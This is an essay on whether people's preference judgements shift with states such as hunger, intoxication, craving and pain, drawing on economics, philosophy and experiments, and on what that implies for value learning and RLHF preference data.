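# One Evaluator or Several: How Human Preference Judgements Vary with a Person's State, and What This Means for Value Learning

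## The question and the ideas it depends on

People often rank the same options differently when they are drunk, stressed, hungry or tired than when they are sober, calm, fed or rested. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how to interpret this. Some hold that a person has a single set of preferences and sometimes gets them wrong, while others hold that she ranks outcomes by different standards in different conditions and that none of these standards is mistaken. The disagreement now matters to engineers because they train AI systems on human judgements, which can vary with the state of the person giving them.

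A woman meets friends on a Thursday evening. At six o'clock, sober, she wants to stop at two drinks because she works the next day. At nine, after two drinks, she wants a third. On Friday morning she again thinks two would have been better. Each of these is a *preference judgement*, meaning a choice, rating or statement that one option is better than another. Her *state* is her temporary condition when she judges, here sober or drunk. An *evaluator* is whatever produces her preference judgements, described only by how it ranks options. The word implies nothing about separate persons or separate parts of the brain. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. At six o'clock, the two-drink evening might get 10 and the three-drink evening 6. At nine the order is reversed, so no rule that gives each evening one fixed number can match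 both judgements.

*Value learning* means inferring what a person wants from her choices, ratings or statements so that a machine can act on it. Suppose her phone's assistant has learned from years of her Thursday evenings. At six she asks it to call her a taxi at nine, but at nine she wants another round of drinks. The assistant must either call the taxi or help her order.

Experiments with alcohol make the first half of her evening plausible. Christiansen, Townsend and colleagues (2017), in *Bibi ergo sum*, treat it as established that a small first dose reliably increases alcohol-seeking in social drinkers. In *The effect of beliefs about alcohol's acute effects on alcohol priming*, participants drank more in a taste test after alcohol than after a placebo, although their craving did not rise further after the first dose. Craving did differ in *The effect of alcohol cue exposure and acute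 intoxication on inhibitory control*, where the average score for feeling inclined to drink rose from 4.68 to 4.98 after alcohol and fell from 4.74 to 4.27 after a placebo. These results suggest that the desire to drink changes, but they measure craving and the amount of beer drunk rather than rankings of whole evenings, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking changes too.

### The coat and the third drink

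A coat is worth more in the cold. Someone who thinks more about coats in January than in July has not changed her mind, since she can say in July that she will want the coat in January. Economists express this with *state-dependent utility*, a single utility function in which an outcome's worth depends on the state in which the person experiences it. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, write it as *u*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is what the person consumes and *s* is her state when she consumes it. Similarly, as *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* points out, a person may want oranges only if she has eaten apples all week, and this is not inconsistent.

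The puzzle arises when a judgement depends on a different state, that of the judge at the moment of judging. In an example from Krügel and Uhl, a person can spend part of her budget on a handmade surfboard or on a snowboard. It is summer, but the surfboard takes months to make, so she cannot ride it until next summer. She orders it anyway, knowing that in winter she would have decided differently. She would use each board in the same season whenever she made the choice, so only the season of the choice varies.

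The third drink resembles the surfboard more than the coat. Whether she judges it at six or at nine, she would drink it at nine, after two others. If a third drink is more enjoyable after two, she can allow for that at six, just as she allows for January when she buys a coat in July. She may well have allowed for it and still ranked the two-drink evening higher. "She wants it more after two" can mean that a third drink is more enjoyable then, or that she then ranks the same evenings differently.

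### Four explanations of a reversal

Suppose that on many Thursdays, at six and again at nine, a friend asks her to compare the two evenings. Each time, the friend gives her all the relevant information: how the third drink will feel after the first two, how she will sleep, and what Friday will be like.

Noise is the simplest explanation of her reversal. On this account, her ranking never changes and her answers vary randomly around it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a person who rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They drew the case from repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so it shows how widely such answers can vary but is little evidence of how often they do. They also doubt that the person had any preference about the greeting. If the drinker's reversal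 is noise, her answers should lean the same way at both hours. She might favour stopping nine times in ten when sober and six times in ten after two drinks. Unless the noise favours one answer, more of it can bring her close to an even split but cannot take her past it.

A second possibility is that one evaluator makes an error. At six she may underestimate how much she will want the third drink. This would be *projection bias*, the tendency to predict one's wants in another state as too close to one's present wants. Or at nine she may fail to think about Friday. Information should correct both errors, and her two answers should then agree. But a drunk person may hear the facts without taking them in, so a reversal that persists after the briefing could still be a mistake. She may also suffer from weakness of will and say at nine that stopping is better while she orders another. In that case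 her statements would agree across the two states even though her choices differed.

State-dependent utility gives a third explanation, in which she made no mistake and did not really reverse her preference. At six she was thinking of a first drink and at nine of a third, which are different outcomes. Once the friend specifies exactly when she will have the drink, a person with one consistent state-dependent utility function gives the same answer at both hours.

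Finally, there may be several evaluators, in which case the reversal persists even with full information. Sober at six, she correctly predicts what she will say at nine but disagrees with it, and at nine she disagrees with what she remembers saying at six. Within each state her judgements are consistent with one another, which economists can test formally using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

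On the *one-evaluator view*, a person has one set of preferences, and their judgements vary between states because of noise, error or changes in what the options are worth (state-dependent utility). On the *several-evaluators view*, a person in different states ranks the same outcomes by different standards, each of which is internally consistent.

Telling error from disagreement is hard in practice. In the usual experiment, a person in one state makes a choice for a later date, and is then unexpectedly asked to choose again in another state. Krügel and Uhl object that a changed choice fits two explanations equally well. She may have failed to foresee what she would want, or she may have foreseen it and disapproved. To establish the first explanation, they argue, an experimenter would have to offer her a way to commit herself to her first choice and see her turn it down. If the drinker asks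 the barman at six to refuse her a third drink, she has evidently foreseen the reversal. But her request alone does not establish a second evaluator, since someone with one set of preferences and a known weakness would ask the same thing. Krügel and Uhl accept that experiments must distinguish these two cases.

They have a better argument from repetition. Suppose a person orders tomorrow's salad on a full stomach, regrets it at lunch and does the same the next week. If misprediction fully explained this, she would have to keep forgetting her own disappointment. People with long experience of drinking can still repeat the pattern. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Breakdown of Will*, a review of George Ainslie's book of that name, quotes the novelist John Cheever on his own alcoholism. Year after year he read in his journals that he was drinking too much, "and yet each noon I reach for the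 whiskey bottle". Ignorance of the consequences cannot explain that. But Cheever records what he judged at three in the morning and only what he did at noon, so the passage leaves open whether at noon he thought drinking was better or reached for the bottle against his own judgement.

The philosophical literature on temptation treats the noon attitude as a real preference. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a person on a coffee break who can watch no television, one episode or two. Beforehand she ranks one episode first, none second and two last. After the first episode she ranks two first, then one, then none. Afterwards she returns to her original order. If she foresees that she will follow whatever preference she has at the time, she knows that one episode will become two, so she watches none, even though at every moment she prefers one episode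 to none. By the same reasoning the drinker stays at home. Going out and resisting seems better for her, but whether it is better depends on which ranking sets the standard. If her preferences of the moment do, resisting is worse at nine. If her preferences can misrepresent a stable underlying standard, resisting is right because that standard still favours it. The paper favours giving up the idea that current preferences always set the standard, which makes room for the one-evaluator view, but it acknowledges that it does not prove that a stable standard exists in every case.

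Economists have taken both sides on which state should count. Krügel and Uhl observe that when economists attribute a reversal to an excessive desire for immediate rewards, they usually treat the earlier plan as the person's true preference. When they attribute it to a change of state, they usually choose the later preference, which the person holds when the consequences arrive. The third drink fits both descriptions, since at nine the glass is near and the woman is drunk. An economist using the first description would usually side with her sober judgement, and one using the second with her drunk judgement, even though both have the same facts about her.

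### Mill, Sidgwick and the competent judge

The question is older than these models. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill asked how to establish that one pleasure is better than another, and answered that we must ask people who have experienced both. In his view, if all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority's judgement is final.

The drinker knows both evenings well, so she is a competent judge by Mill's test of experience, yet she gives opposite verdicts three hours apart. Mill foresaw something like this. He wrote that people who value the higher pleasure sometimes take the lower from "infirmity of character", choosing the nearer good though they know it is worth less. That is the one-evaluator view with an error added. He also doubted that anyone equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever "knowingly and calmly preferred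 the lower". But the word "calmly" excludes her judgement at nine in advance, when the qualification was supposed to be experience of both pleasures, not a particular mood.

Henry Sidgwick explained in *The Methods of Ethics* why experience is not enough. In the third chapter of Book II, he set aside disagreement between people and considered one person, who compares the same past pleasures differently at different times. This is partly because her mental and bodily condition changes. She undervalues the pleasures of eating when she is full and exaggerates them when she is hungry. When she is in danger, she longs for rest and overlooks how dull it is. She cannot imagine exercise as a great pleasure at the end of a tiring day. Sidgwick argued that all such comparisons can be distorted in this way because at least one of the pleasures is normally imagined rather than felt.

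Even a perfectly calm judge is likely to underrate many pleasures, because they need desire or excitement beforehand to reach their full strength. Sidgwick had a similar complaint about Plato, who let the philosopher decide between intellectual and sensual pleasure because the philosopher had tried both. Sidgwick suggested that the philosopher's constitution might make sensual pleasures feeble for him. The sober woman at six is somewhat like the philosopher, because she remembers third drinks but is not in the condition that made them attractive.

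Sidgwick still treated a person as one evaluator. He doubted that the mind is ever a "perfectly neutral and colourless medium" for imagining pleasures, so he proposed comparing them at different times and in different moods, trusting the result where the answers agree and averaging them where they do not. He expected this to give only a rough approximation. Averaging makes sense if each mood gives a distorted reading of one true quantity, and Sidgwick admitted that he was assuming such a quantity exists and that experience could not verify this. If a person judges by different standards when sober and when drunk, there is no single quantity for the average to estimate.

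A century later, the economist Thomas Schelling took the other approach. In work from 1984 that Krügel and Uhl revive, he described "alternating preferences", which change back and forth over years, days or even minutes. He proposed treating a person who has them as several selves dealing strategically with one another, and thought it might be impossible to compare or add those selves' utilities.

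### Why value learning needs an answer

Researchers have suggested *value learning*, in which artificial agents learn values during development, rather as children do, because writing values directly into an agent is very challenging and mistakes could have grave consequences (Armstrong, 2015, *Motivated Value Selection*). One widely used method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three stages (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). Developers first train a language model on example responses. Human raters then compare pairs of its outputs, and developers use these comparisons to build a *reward model*, a learned function that scores an output by how much it predicts people will prefer it. Finally, developers train the language model to produce outputs that score well on the reward model, while keeping it close to the model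 from the first stage.

The standard method treats each comparison as a noisy sample of one fixed preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk question this and suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that raters under sustained strain may reward different things than they otherwise would. They have not measured such an effect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives a separate reason for doubt, since raters in its experiments did not notice swaps in their recorded preferences.

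Fitting one utility function to a person's judgements assumes that she has one evaluator. Suppose a drinker's assistant has a hundred of her judgements, fifty from six o'clock that all favour stopping after two drinks and fifty from nine o'clock that all favour a third. If it pools them, the best single function rates the two options equally, although she was never indifferent between them. With eighty sober judgements and twenty drunk ones, the assistant would conclude that she leans towards stopping, and the strength of that leaning would depend on when it asked. Pooling is the right procedure if her answers differ only by noise. If one state produces errors, the learner has to know which state and correct for it. If her utility is state-dependent, it has to record the condition in which she will experience each outcome. If there are several evaluators, more data of the same kind will not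 help, because someone must first decide what "what she wants" refers to. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on people whose own motives conflict, lists some candidates: whatever her motives jointly lead her to do, what each motive favours separately, or a compromise that cannot be improved for one motive without making it worse for another. For the drinker, the first candidate means a third drink, and the second gives the assistant two incompatible instructions.

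## Hunger, craving and labour pain: whether judgements favour the state they are made in

People who shop for groceries while hungry tend to buy too much. They know they will not be this hungry all week, but their choices still lean towards what they want at that moment. A person is in a hot state when a drive such as hunger, craving, pain or fatigue is acting on her, and in a cold state when none is. In either state she finds it hard to imagine what she will want in the other, a difficulty psychologists call the *hot-cold empathy gap*. George Loewenstein, who developed the idea in the 1990s, and his colleagues compared it to the difficulty of understanding another person's feelings. If they are right, a person's judgement about a later state will favour the state she is in when she makes it, and some reversals that look like disagreements between evaluators will be failures to imagine the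 other state.

### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this on 200 people who worked in banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. The experimenters said they were giving away free snacks and hid the fact that they were running a study. Each worker chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit (apples or bananas) or something less healthy (Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps or coated nuts). Half the workers chose after lunch, when most would be full, and half chose late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Within each half, fifty were to receive their snack just after lunch and fifty at about half past four or five in the afternoon.

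The percentages choosing an unhealthy snack for the following week were:

| State when choosing | To eat when hungry | To eat when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Workers in both states allowed for how they would feel later. Among the hungry, the share choosing an unhealthy snack was 36 points lower if they would be eating it after lunch. Among the full, it was 30 points higher if they would be eating it late in the afternoon. These two figures measure how far people adjusted, although Read and van Leeuwen present them as the sizes of the empathy gaps. The gap is the adjustment people failed to make, which we can measure by comparing workers who chose for the same future state. Of those who would be hungry, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if they were already hungry and 56% if they were full, a difference of 22 points. For those who would be full, the difference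 was 16 points. Present hunger should not have affected these choices, but its effect was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

The experimenters inferred hunger from the time of day, so end-of-day tiredness may have contributed to the results. They also put different people in each group, so nobody chose for the same future occasion once while hungry and once while full. The results show a tendency in the group's choices, but they do not show that hunger reversed any one person's ranking.

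When the experimenters came back a week later, they told the workers they could take any snack they liked and claimed not to know what anyone had chosen before. Of the 99 workers who had picked fruit, about 70 now took something unhealthy. Of the 101 who had picked something unhealthy, about five switched to fruit. If their choices had varied randomly around a fixed tendency, roughly equal numbers should have switched in each direction.

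Hunger does not explain most of this. One group chose after lunch and also received their snacks after lunch, so their fullness when choosing was a good guide to how full they would be later. In advance, 26% of them chose an unhealthy snack, but about 70% took one on the day. In the group that was hungry both times, the share rose from 78% to about 92%.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute this second effect to the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. In their numerical example, a healthy option yields 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while an unhealthy one yields 100 at once and 100 later. Suppose a person counts later benefits at half their value. If she can have either option now, the healthy one is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150, so she chooses the unhealthy one. If both are a week away, she halves all the benefits, so the healthy one is worth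 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100, and she chooses the healthy one. Her choice can change in this way even if she predicts her appetite correctly. Read and van Leeuwen compare such workers to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers feel the desire and know how strong it is, but they promise self-control later that they will not exercise now.

### The projection bias model

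In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave the first of these effects, the pull of the present state, a mathematical form. They start from state-dependent utility, *u*(*c*, *s*), the worth of consuming *c* in state *s*. A person who is now in state *s′* predicts that in state *s* her utility will be

(1 − α)*u*(*c*, *s*) + α*u*(*c*, *s′*).

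The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of projection bias. At 0, a person predicts her future tastes correctly, and at 1 she assumes they will be the same as her present ones. In between, she knows which way her tastes will change but underestimates how much.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and α is 0.5. When she is hungry and imagines being full, she predicts 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, which is 4 too high. When she is full and imagines being hungry, she predicts 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is 4 too low. The two errors are the same size, even though her judgement when full may feel more reasonable.

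Whether these errors lead to a bad choice depends on the alternative. Suppose she can instead have an apple worth 5 to her in either state. When hungry, she wrongly orders the snack for a time when she will be full. When full, she correctly orders the snack for a time when she will be hungry, because even her low estimate of 6 is higher than the apple's value. If the apple is worth 7, she chooses correctly when hungry and wrongly when full. An observer who saw only her choices when the apple was worth 5 might conclude that only hunger distorts judgement.

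Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the snack choices fit this pattern if people's choices for their current state reflect their true preferences. On that assumption, the share of unhealthy choices should differ by 52 points between hungry (78%) and full (26%). When choosing for the other state, the hungry workers adjusted by 36 points and the full workers by 30. Treating percentages as utilities, which is only a rough guide, gives α of about 0.3 for the hungry and 0.4 for the full.

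They also describe an experiment on coffee mugs that is a closer match. People who had been given a mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. When the experimenters paid them for accurate guesses about the other side, owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93 and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses imply an α of about 0.45. The participants were predicting other people's prices, not their own, but the two groups were about equally far off.

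The formula assumes this symmetry, so it cannot be evidence for it. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their simple version cannot describe someone who predicts hunger well when full but predicts fullness badly when hungry. In 2013, Geoffrey Fisher and Antonio Rangel, of the California Institute of Technology, tested both directions by having hungry and full participants bid money for foods, knowing for each food whether they would be hungry or full when they ate it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"* reports that hungry bidders overvalued food they would eat when full by about as much as full bidders undervalued food they would eat when hungry. Read and van Leeuwen had also found no sign that the effect of present hunger depended on future hunger.

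These results count against treating a calm person's judgements as neutral and using them to correct everyone else's. Someone who has just eaten is also in a bodily state that affects what she expects to want. Under the model, though, each person is right about the snack's value to someone in her own state, whether hungry or full.

Errors of equal size can also do unequal damage over time. Loewenstein and colleagues consider a shopper who overvalues a durable good, such as a tent, on some days and undervalues it on others. With a single chance to buy, she is as likely to buy wrongly as to refrain wrongly. But if she can return to the shop, she can still buy the tent after a day of undervaluing it, whereas one day of overvaluing it leaves her with a tent that is harder to return than it was to buy. On average she buys too much. An assistant that carried out each request as it arrived would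 likewise act too often wherever its actions were hard to reverse.

Noise may be an exception to the model. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that people expect to get used to a noisy environment but tend to find it more and more irritating. These people predict the wrong direction of change, which no value of α between 0 and 1 can describe.

### A dose in five days

Hunger is mild compared with drug craving. Gary Badger and colleagues studied craving in 13 people addicted to heroin who were taking buprenorphine, a substitute drug. Over eight weeks, according to the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, the patients went through lists of 12 sums of money between $0 and $100 and chose between each sum and an extra dose. The researchers picked one of the 12 choices at random and carried it out, so the patients had a reason to answer truthfully. The patients filled in some lists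 just before their regular dose, when craving was strongest, and others just after it.

The median price for an extra dose straight away was $75 before the regular dose and $50 after it. State-dependent utility can account for that difference, since the drug may be worth more to someone who is craving it. For an extra dose in five days' time, the patients gave a price of $60 before their regular dose and $35 after it. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) explains that their next regular dose would be overdue by then. These two prices should therefore have agreed, because the patients were valuing the same dose for the same future condition whenever they answered.

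Under the projection bias model, the craving patient is the better judge because she is already in the state she will be in when the dose arrives. The satisfied patient undervalues the dose, and the prices suggest that her error is large. A five-day delay lowered the median price by $15 in both conditions, from $75 to $60 for craving patients and from $50 to $35 for satisfied patients. If the delay alone explains that drop, satisfied patients priced the future dose exactly as if they would still be satisfied when it arrived, so α would be 1. This reading is fragile because it rests on the medians of 13 people and craving may change how much a delay matters. The study also provides little evidence about the opposite error, because the extra dose in five days would reach patients who were craving again.

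Warren Bickel, one of the researchers, thinks this kind of underestimate could help explain relapse. Patients who feel settled in treatment may expect to cope without it and then be surprised by how strong their craving is. In that case, their calm leads them to take a risk, and they would be safer if they could remember what craving is like.

But a patient could also set a price of $35 without mispredicting her craving. Just after a dose, she may know that she will crave another in five days and still put a low price on it because she would rather depend less on the drug.

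The patients' long experience may be weaker evidence for several evaluators than Krügel and Uhl suppose. The patients had used opioids for years, and the study took them in and out of craving for eight weeks. Krügel and Uhl doubt that they would keep forgetting what craving was like, as they would have to if misprediction rather than disapproval explained their choices. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, a 2006 paper by the psychologist Loran Nordgren and colleagues, makes such forgetting more plausible. Tired people attributed past behaviour mainly to drives such as fatigue, while rested people gave those drives too little weight and attributed the behaviour to other causes. They did this even when the behaviour was their own, and the effect proved hard to overcome. If present states affect memory as well as foresight, a person could go through craving hundreds of times and still not learn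 what to expect from it.

### Before, during and after labour

Researchers can question the same woman before, during and after labour pain, which allows a comparison that the snack study lacks. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) reports women's preferences about anaesthesia at each of these stages. About a month before the birth, and again in early labour, women preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour their preference shifted towards avoiding pain, and about a month after the birth it had shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

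A month after labour, the women's judgement had returned to roughly where it started. If they had underestimated the pain beforehand, they would have learned in labour how bad it was, and their later judgement should have moved towards the one they gave then. The return is what we would expect if women weigh pain against the drawbacks of anaesthesia by different standards when they are in pain and when they are not. Of the four cases, this one therefore best fits the several-evaluators view.

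It still does not establish that view. If calm people underrate the force of past drives as well as future ones, a woman a month after the birth may no longer appreciate how much the pain mattered. She remembers that it hurt, and perhaps that she asked for relief, but not the feeling that made relief seem worth having. Her "before" and "after" answers would then contain the same mistake. As the paper's title indicates, Christensen-Szalanski analysed the change in terms of discounting, with pain counting for more as it comes closer. Read and van Leeuwen gave the same kind of explanation for the workers who switched away from fruit. If closeness alone were responsible, we might expect preferences to shift gradually as the due date approached, so the shift during active labour looks more like an effect of pain. But pain becomes severe and immediate together in labour, so the timing cannot fully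 separate the two effects. None of these explanations settles which of her judgements a midwife should follow.

The studies so far concern what people want for themselves. *Evaluating Eve* (2007), also by Nordgren and colleagues, looked at how people judge impulsive acts, such as giving in to hunger. People in a visceral state (one driven by a bodily need or urge) judged such acts more favourably than people who were not. This extends the pattern from predictions to evaluations, since someone assessing another person's lapse is not predicting her own appetite.

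Hungry people may judge a lapse more leniently than full people do because they disagree about the facts, even if their standards are the same. Suppose a hungry observer and a full one both believe that a stronger urge makes a lapse more excusable. If the hungry observer thinks the urge was much stronger than the full one does, they can reach different verdicts from the same principle. The earlier finding about how tired and rested people explain behaviour makes this quite likely. To find a real difference in standards, an experimenter would have to get both observers to agree about the strength of the urge and then see whether they still disagreed about the act.

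### Separating misprediction from disagreement

The snack example shows why ratings alone cannot decide between the two views. With α at 0.5, a hungry woman rates a snack at 10 if she eats it hungry and 6 if she eats it full. When she is full, her ratings for the same two cases are 6 and 2. These four numbers could come from one evaluator with projection bias, or from two evaluators with perfect foresight, if the one who judges when she is hungry values every snack four points more than the one who judges when she is full. The formula fits both because it starts from the assumption that a person's true preferences are consistent and the rest is error.

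An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by asking her, while she is full, what rating she will give when she is hungry. If she mispredicts, she will answer 6 and be surprised later when she says 10. If she disagrees with her hungry judgement, she will correctly answer 10 but still insist that the snack is worth 6. The experimenter could then show her records of her past answers and see whether she still rates it 6.

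Several studies have asked for forecasts of this kind and found that people mispredict. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how strong their later urge would be. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who were shown a coffee mug imagined owning it and stated the lowest price they would sell it for. When they later received the mug, they asked for significantly more. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year ahead. Compared with what they later reported, those who received a kidney had overestimated it and those who did not had underestimated it.

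Information can narrow such gaps too. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people not on dialysis predicted that life on it would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated theirs at 0.56. In related research, Peter Ubel and colleagues sometimes brought healthy people's predictions closer to patients' own ratings by getting them to think more carefully about how people adapt. We would expect this correction if a single evaluator had misjudged the facts. But when the average prediction moves only part of the way, the remaining gap could include both error that further thought would remove and a difference in standards.

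Fisher and Rangel's bidding experiment is similarly ambiguous. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, the errors came from changes in how tasty people expected the food to be and in how much weight they gave to taste. Perceived healthiness did not seem to matter. A mistaken expectation about taste is an error of foresight that better information might correct. Giving taste more weight could also be an error of foresight, if the bidder is trying to predict how much she will care about taste later, or it could be a change in the standard she applies now.

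Mispredicted hunger is least likely to explain the choices of the workers who were full on both occasions, because they were already in the state they had to imagine. Yet many of them switched from fruit to chocolate. Read and van Leeuwen believe that these workers were imposing self-control on their future selves, but the experiment gave nobody a chance to commit to fruit, so we do not know how many of them expected to switch. Nobody asked the workers who took the chocolate whether they now thought it the better choice or were giving in against their own judgement. The switch could therefore come from a second evaluator or from weakness of will in a person who has only one.

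As with the drinker's request to the barman, the fact that someone foresees how hunger will affect her choices would not be enough to show that she has a second evaluator. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest in a footnote that someone might know she overshops when hungry and still misjudge each purchase as she makes it. If she writes a list after breakfast and sticks to it, she is only guarding against that mistake.

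If projection bias were the only problem, a value learner could manage it by recording the state in which a person judged and the state in which she would experience the outcome, then relying on judgements for which the two matched. Of the four snack ratings, it would keep the 10 and the 2 and discard both 6s. But in Read and van Leeuwen's after-lunch group, whose states matched, 26% chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead and about 70% took one on the day. Among workers who were hungry when they chose a snack for after lunch, 42% chose an unhealthy one. That is too many if the learner treats the matched group's advance choices as correct, and too few if it treats the choices on the day as correct, though still closer to the 70% than the advance choices of workers who had just eaten.

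## Alcohol: whether drinkers' choices are consistent

A value learner that records a person's state along with each judgement still has to decide what to do when her drunk and sober judgements conflict. This depends partly on whether her drunk judgements are consistent with one another. If alcohol makes her choices inconsistent, the learner can give them little weight and rely on what she chooses when sober, but if they follow a stable ranking, it needs some other reason to ignore them. Economists test for this kind of consistency with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and three economists have used it to test the choices of customers at a bar.

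### How GARP works

Suppose a woman has $10 to spend on drinks and meals. On Monday she is sober, a drink costs $1 and a meal costs $2, and she buys 2 drinks and 4 meals. On Friday she is drunk and the prices have swapped, so a drink costs $2 and a meal costs $1. She buys 4 drinks and 2 meals. Both times she spends the whole $10, but either bundle would have been cheaper at the other day's prices:

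| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 drinks, 4 meals (chosen sober) | $10 | $8 |
| 4 drinks, 2 meals (chosen drunk) | $8 | $10 |

On Monday she could have had Friday's bundle plus two more drinks, but she chose a different bundle. If she prefers more to less, she must have preferred Monday's bundle to Friday's. On Friday she could have had Monday's bundle with $2 to spare, so by the same reasoning she must have preferred Friday's bundle then, and no single utility function fits both choices.

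The formal definition in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* extends this to longer chains of choices. If someone buys bundle *x* at prices *p* when *y* would have cost no more (*p·x* ≥ *p·y*), she directly reveals that she likes *x* at least as much as *y*. If *y* would have cost less, she reveals that she strictly prefers *x*. If she chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, she reveals that she likes *x* at least as much as *z*. She then violates GARP if she also buys *z* when *x* would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a person's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function, on which more is always better, fits all of them.

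Neither Monday's choice nor Friday's violates GARP alone, because a single choice never can. Suppose, then, that the woman makes many choices, always spending a fifth of her money on drinks and the rest on meals when sober, and four fifths on drinks when drunk. Each habit maximises a utility function, so she could make any number of choices in either state without violating GARP. Her choices can violate it only when an economist pools them across the two states.

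Even a test that pools her sober and drunk choices can miss the difference. If drinks had cost $2 on Monday and $1 on Friday, with meals at $1 and then $2, the same habits would have led her to buy 1 drink and 8 meals when sober, and 8 drinks and 1 meal when drunk. Either bundle would have cost $17 at the other day's prices, so she could not have afforded it. These two choices satisfy GARP, and an economist could take her for a person with one set of preferences who buys more of whatever is cheap. Identical prices on both days would not reveal the difference either, because her two bundles would cost the same and GARP allows her to be indifferent between them. To detect two rankings reliably, an experimenter needs many choices at varied prices in each state.

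Economists measure the size of a violation with Afriat's efficiency index, which is the fraction of the person's budgets that remains when they are shrunk just enough to remove the contradiction. Here it is 0.8, because with $8 on each day she could no longer have bought the rejected bundle with money to spare. Someone who assumed she had one utility function would conclude that she had wasted up to a fifth of her money, although in each state she spent all of it as she wanted.

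A person can satisfy GARP and still choose badly. Someone who spends everything on drink at any price passes, because a utility function that counts only drinks fits her choices. The title of *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* suggests that even a worm can do well on tests of this kind. GARP tests whether choices are consistent with one another, so a drinker who consistently ignores how she will feel the next morning can still pass.

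### Choices in a New York bar

*An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar* (Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro, 2013) reports three experiments on drinkers. According to *An economist walks into a bar* (Nathan E. Science, 2014), the researchers took a breathalyzer and a laptop to a bar on New York's Lower East Side and recruited 317 men and women who had drunk varying amounts. They asked them to choose between combinations of sliders (small burgers) and dumplings, and between cash lotteries, and looked for inconsistencies.

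Besides GARP, they tested the independence axiom, a consistency condition for choices under risk. If someone prefers one gamble to another, she should still prefer it when both have the same chance of being replaced by some third outcome. For example, a person who prefers a sure $30 to an even chance of $70 should also prefer a one-in-four chance of $30 to a one-in-eight chance of $70. The second pair is the first with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing instead. Together with a few other conditions, independence implies that a person chooses as if maximising the average utility of the possible outcomes.

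People with blood alcohol well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP and independence about as often as sober people did. This counts against the idea that alcohol simply makes choices noisier, since we would then expect the drunkest customers to contradict themselves more often. However, very drunk people who agree to work through choices on a laptop may be unusually composed for the amount they have drunk.

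Burghart and colleagues compared different people at different levels of blood alcohol, so their experiments cannot show that one person holds two rankings. Both sober and drunk participants chose consistently, but no participant was tested in both states. We would expect these results if each person had one consistent ranking when sober and another when drunk, and equally if each had a single ranking that alcohol did not change.

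The third experiment tested whether people's preferences varied with blood alcohol. Men's willingness to take risks did not. Women with little alcohol in their blood were more cautious than men, but women with more alcohol in their blood were less cautious than those with little. Burghart and colleagues estimated that the difference between the sexes would disappear at nearly twice the legal limit. If alcohol caused this, women's choices would stay consistent as they drank while their ranking of gambles changed, which is close to what the several-evaluators view predicts. But the women who were drunk that night may have been bolder than the others before they arrived.

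### What drink changes in the laboratory

Experimenters can reduce this problem by recruiting volunteers and deciding what they drink. The economist Antonio Filippin and his colleagues did so in *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*. They found that alcohol made people more impatient, but found no effect on risk tolerance. People with more alcohol in their blood also gave less money to charities.

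The researchers also checked whether alcohol changed the value of money itself, which could have explained these results as state-dependent utility. Participants said how much they would pay for a radio-videogame, and the amount did not vary significantly with blood alcohol. That makes it less likely that drunk participants treated gambles or donations differently because a euro was worth less to them. The greater impatience is relevant to the woman who wants a third drink at nine o'clock. If alcohol makes people put more weight on what they can have now, that alone would lead her to favour the drink over a good night's sleep, however well she understood both.

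Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, found that alcohol made people more cooperative in strategic games and more generous in dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. This may be compatible with the earlier result on generosity, since giving to a person in an experiment is different from giving to an organisation. Still, the two results make it hard to describe a typical drunk evaluator as either selfish or kind.

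Findings on attitudes to uncertainty are also mixed. In *Alcohol reduces aversion to ambiguity*, 100 people chose between a risky urn and an ambiguous one. In such experiments, the odds are known for the risky urn and unknown for the ambiguous one. People with more alcohol in their blood chose the ambiguous urn more often (p = 0.03). Their choices were unrelated to how much alcohol they thought was in their blood, so beliefs about being drunk probably do not explain the difference. The difference was among men, whereas in the New York bar men's attitude to known risks did not vary with alcohol level.

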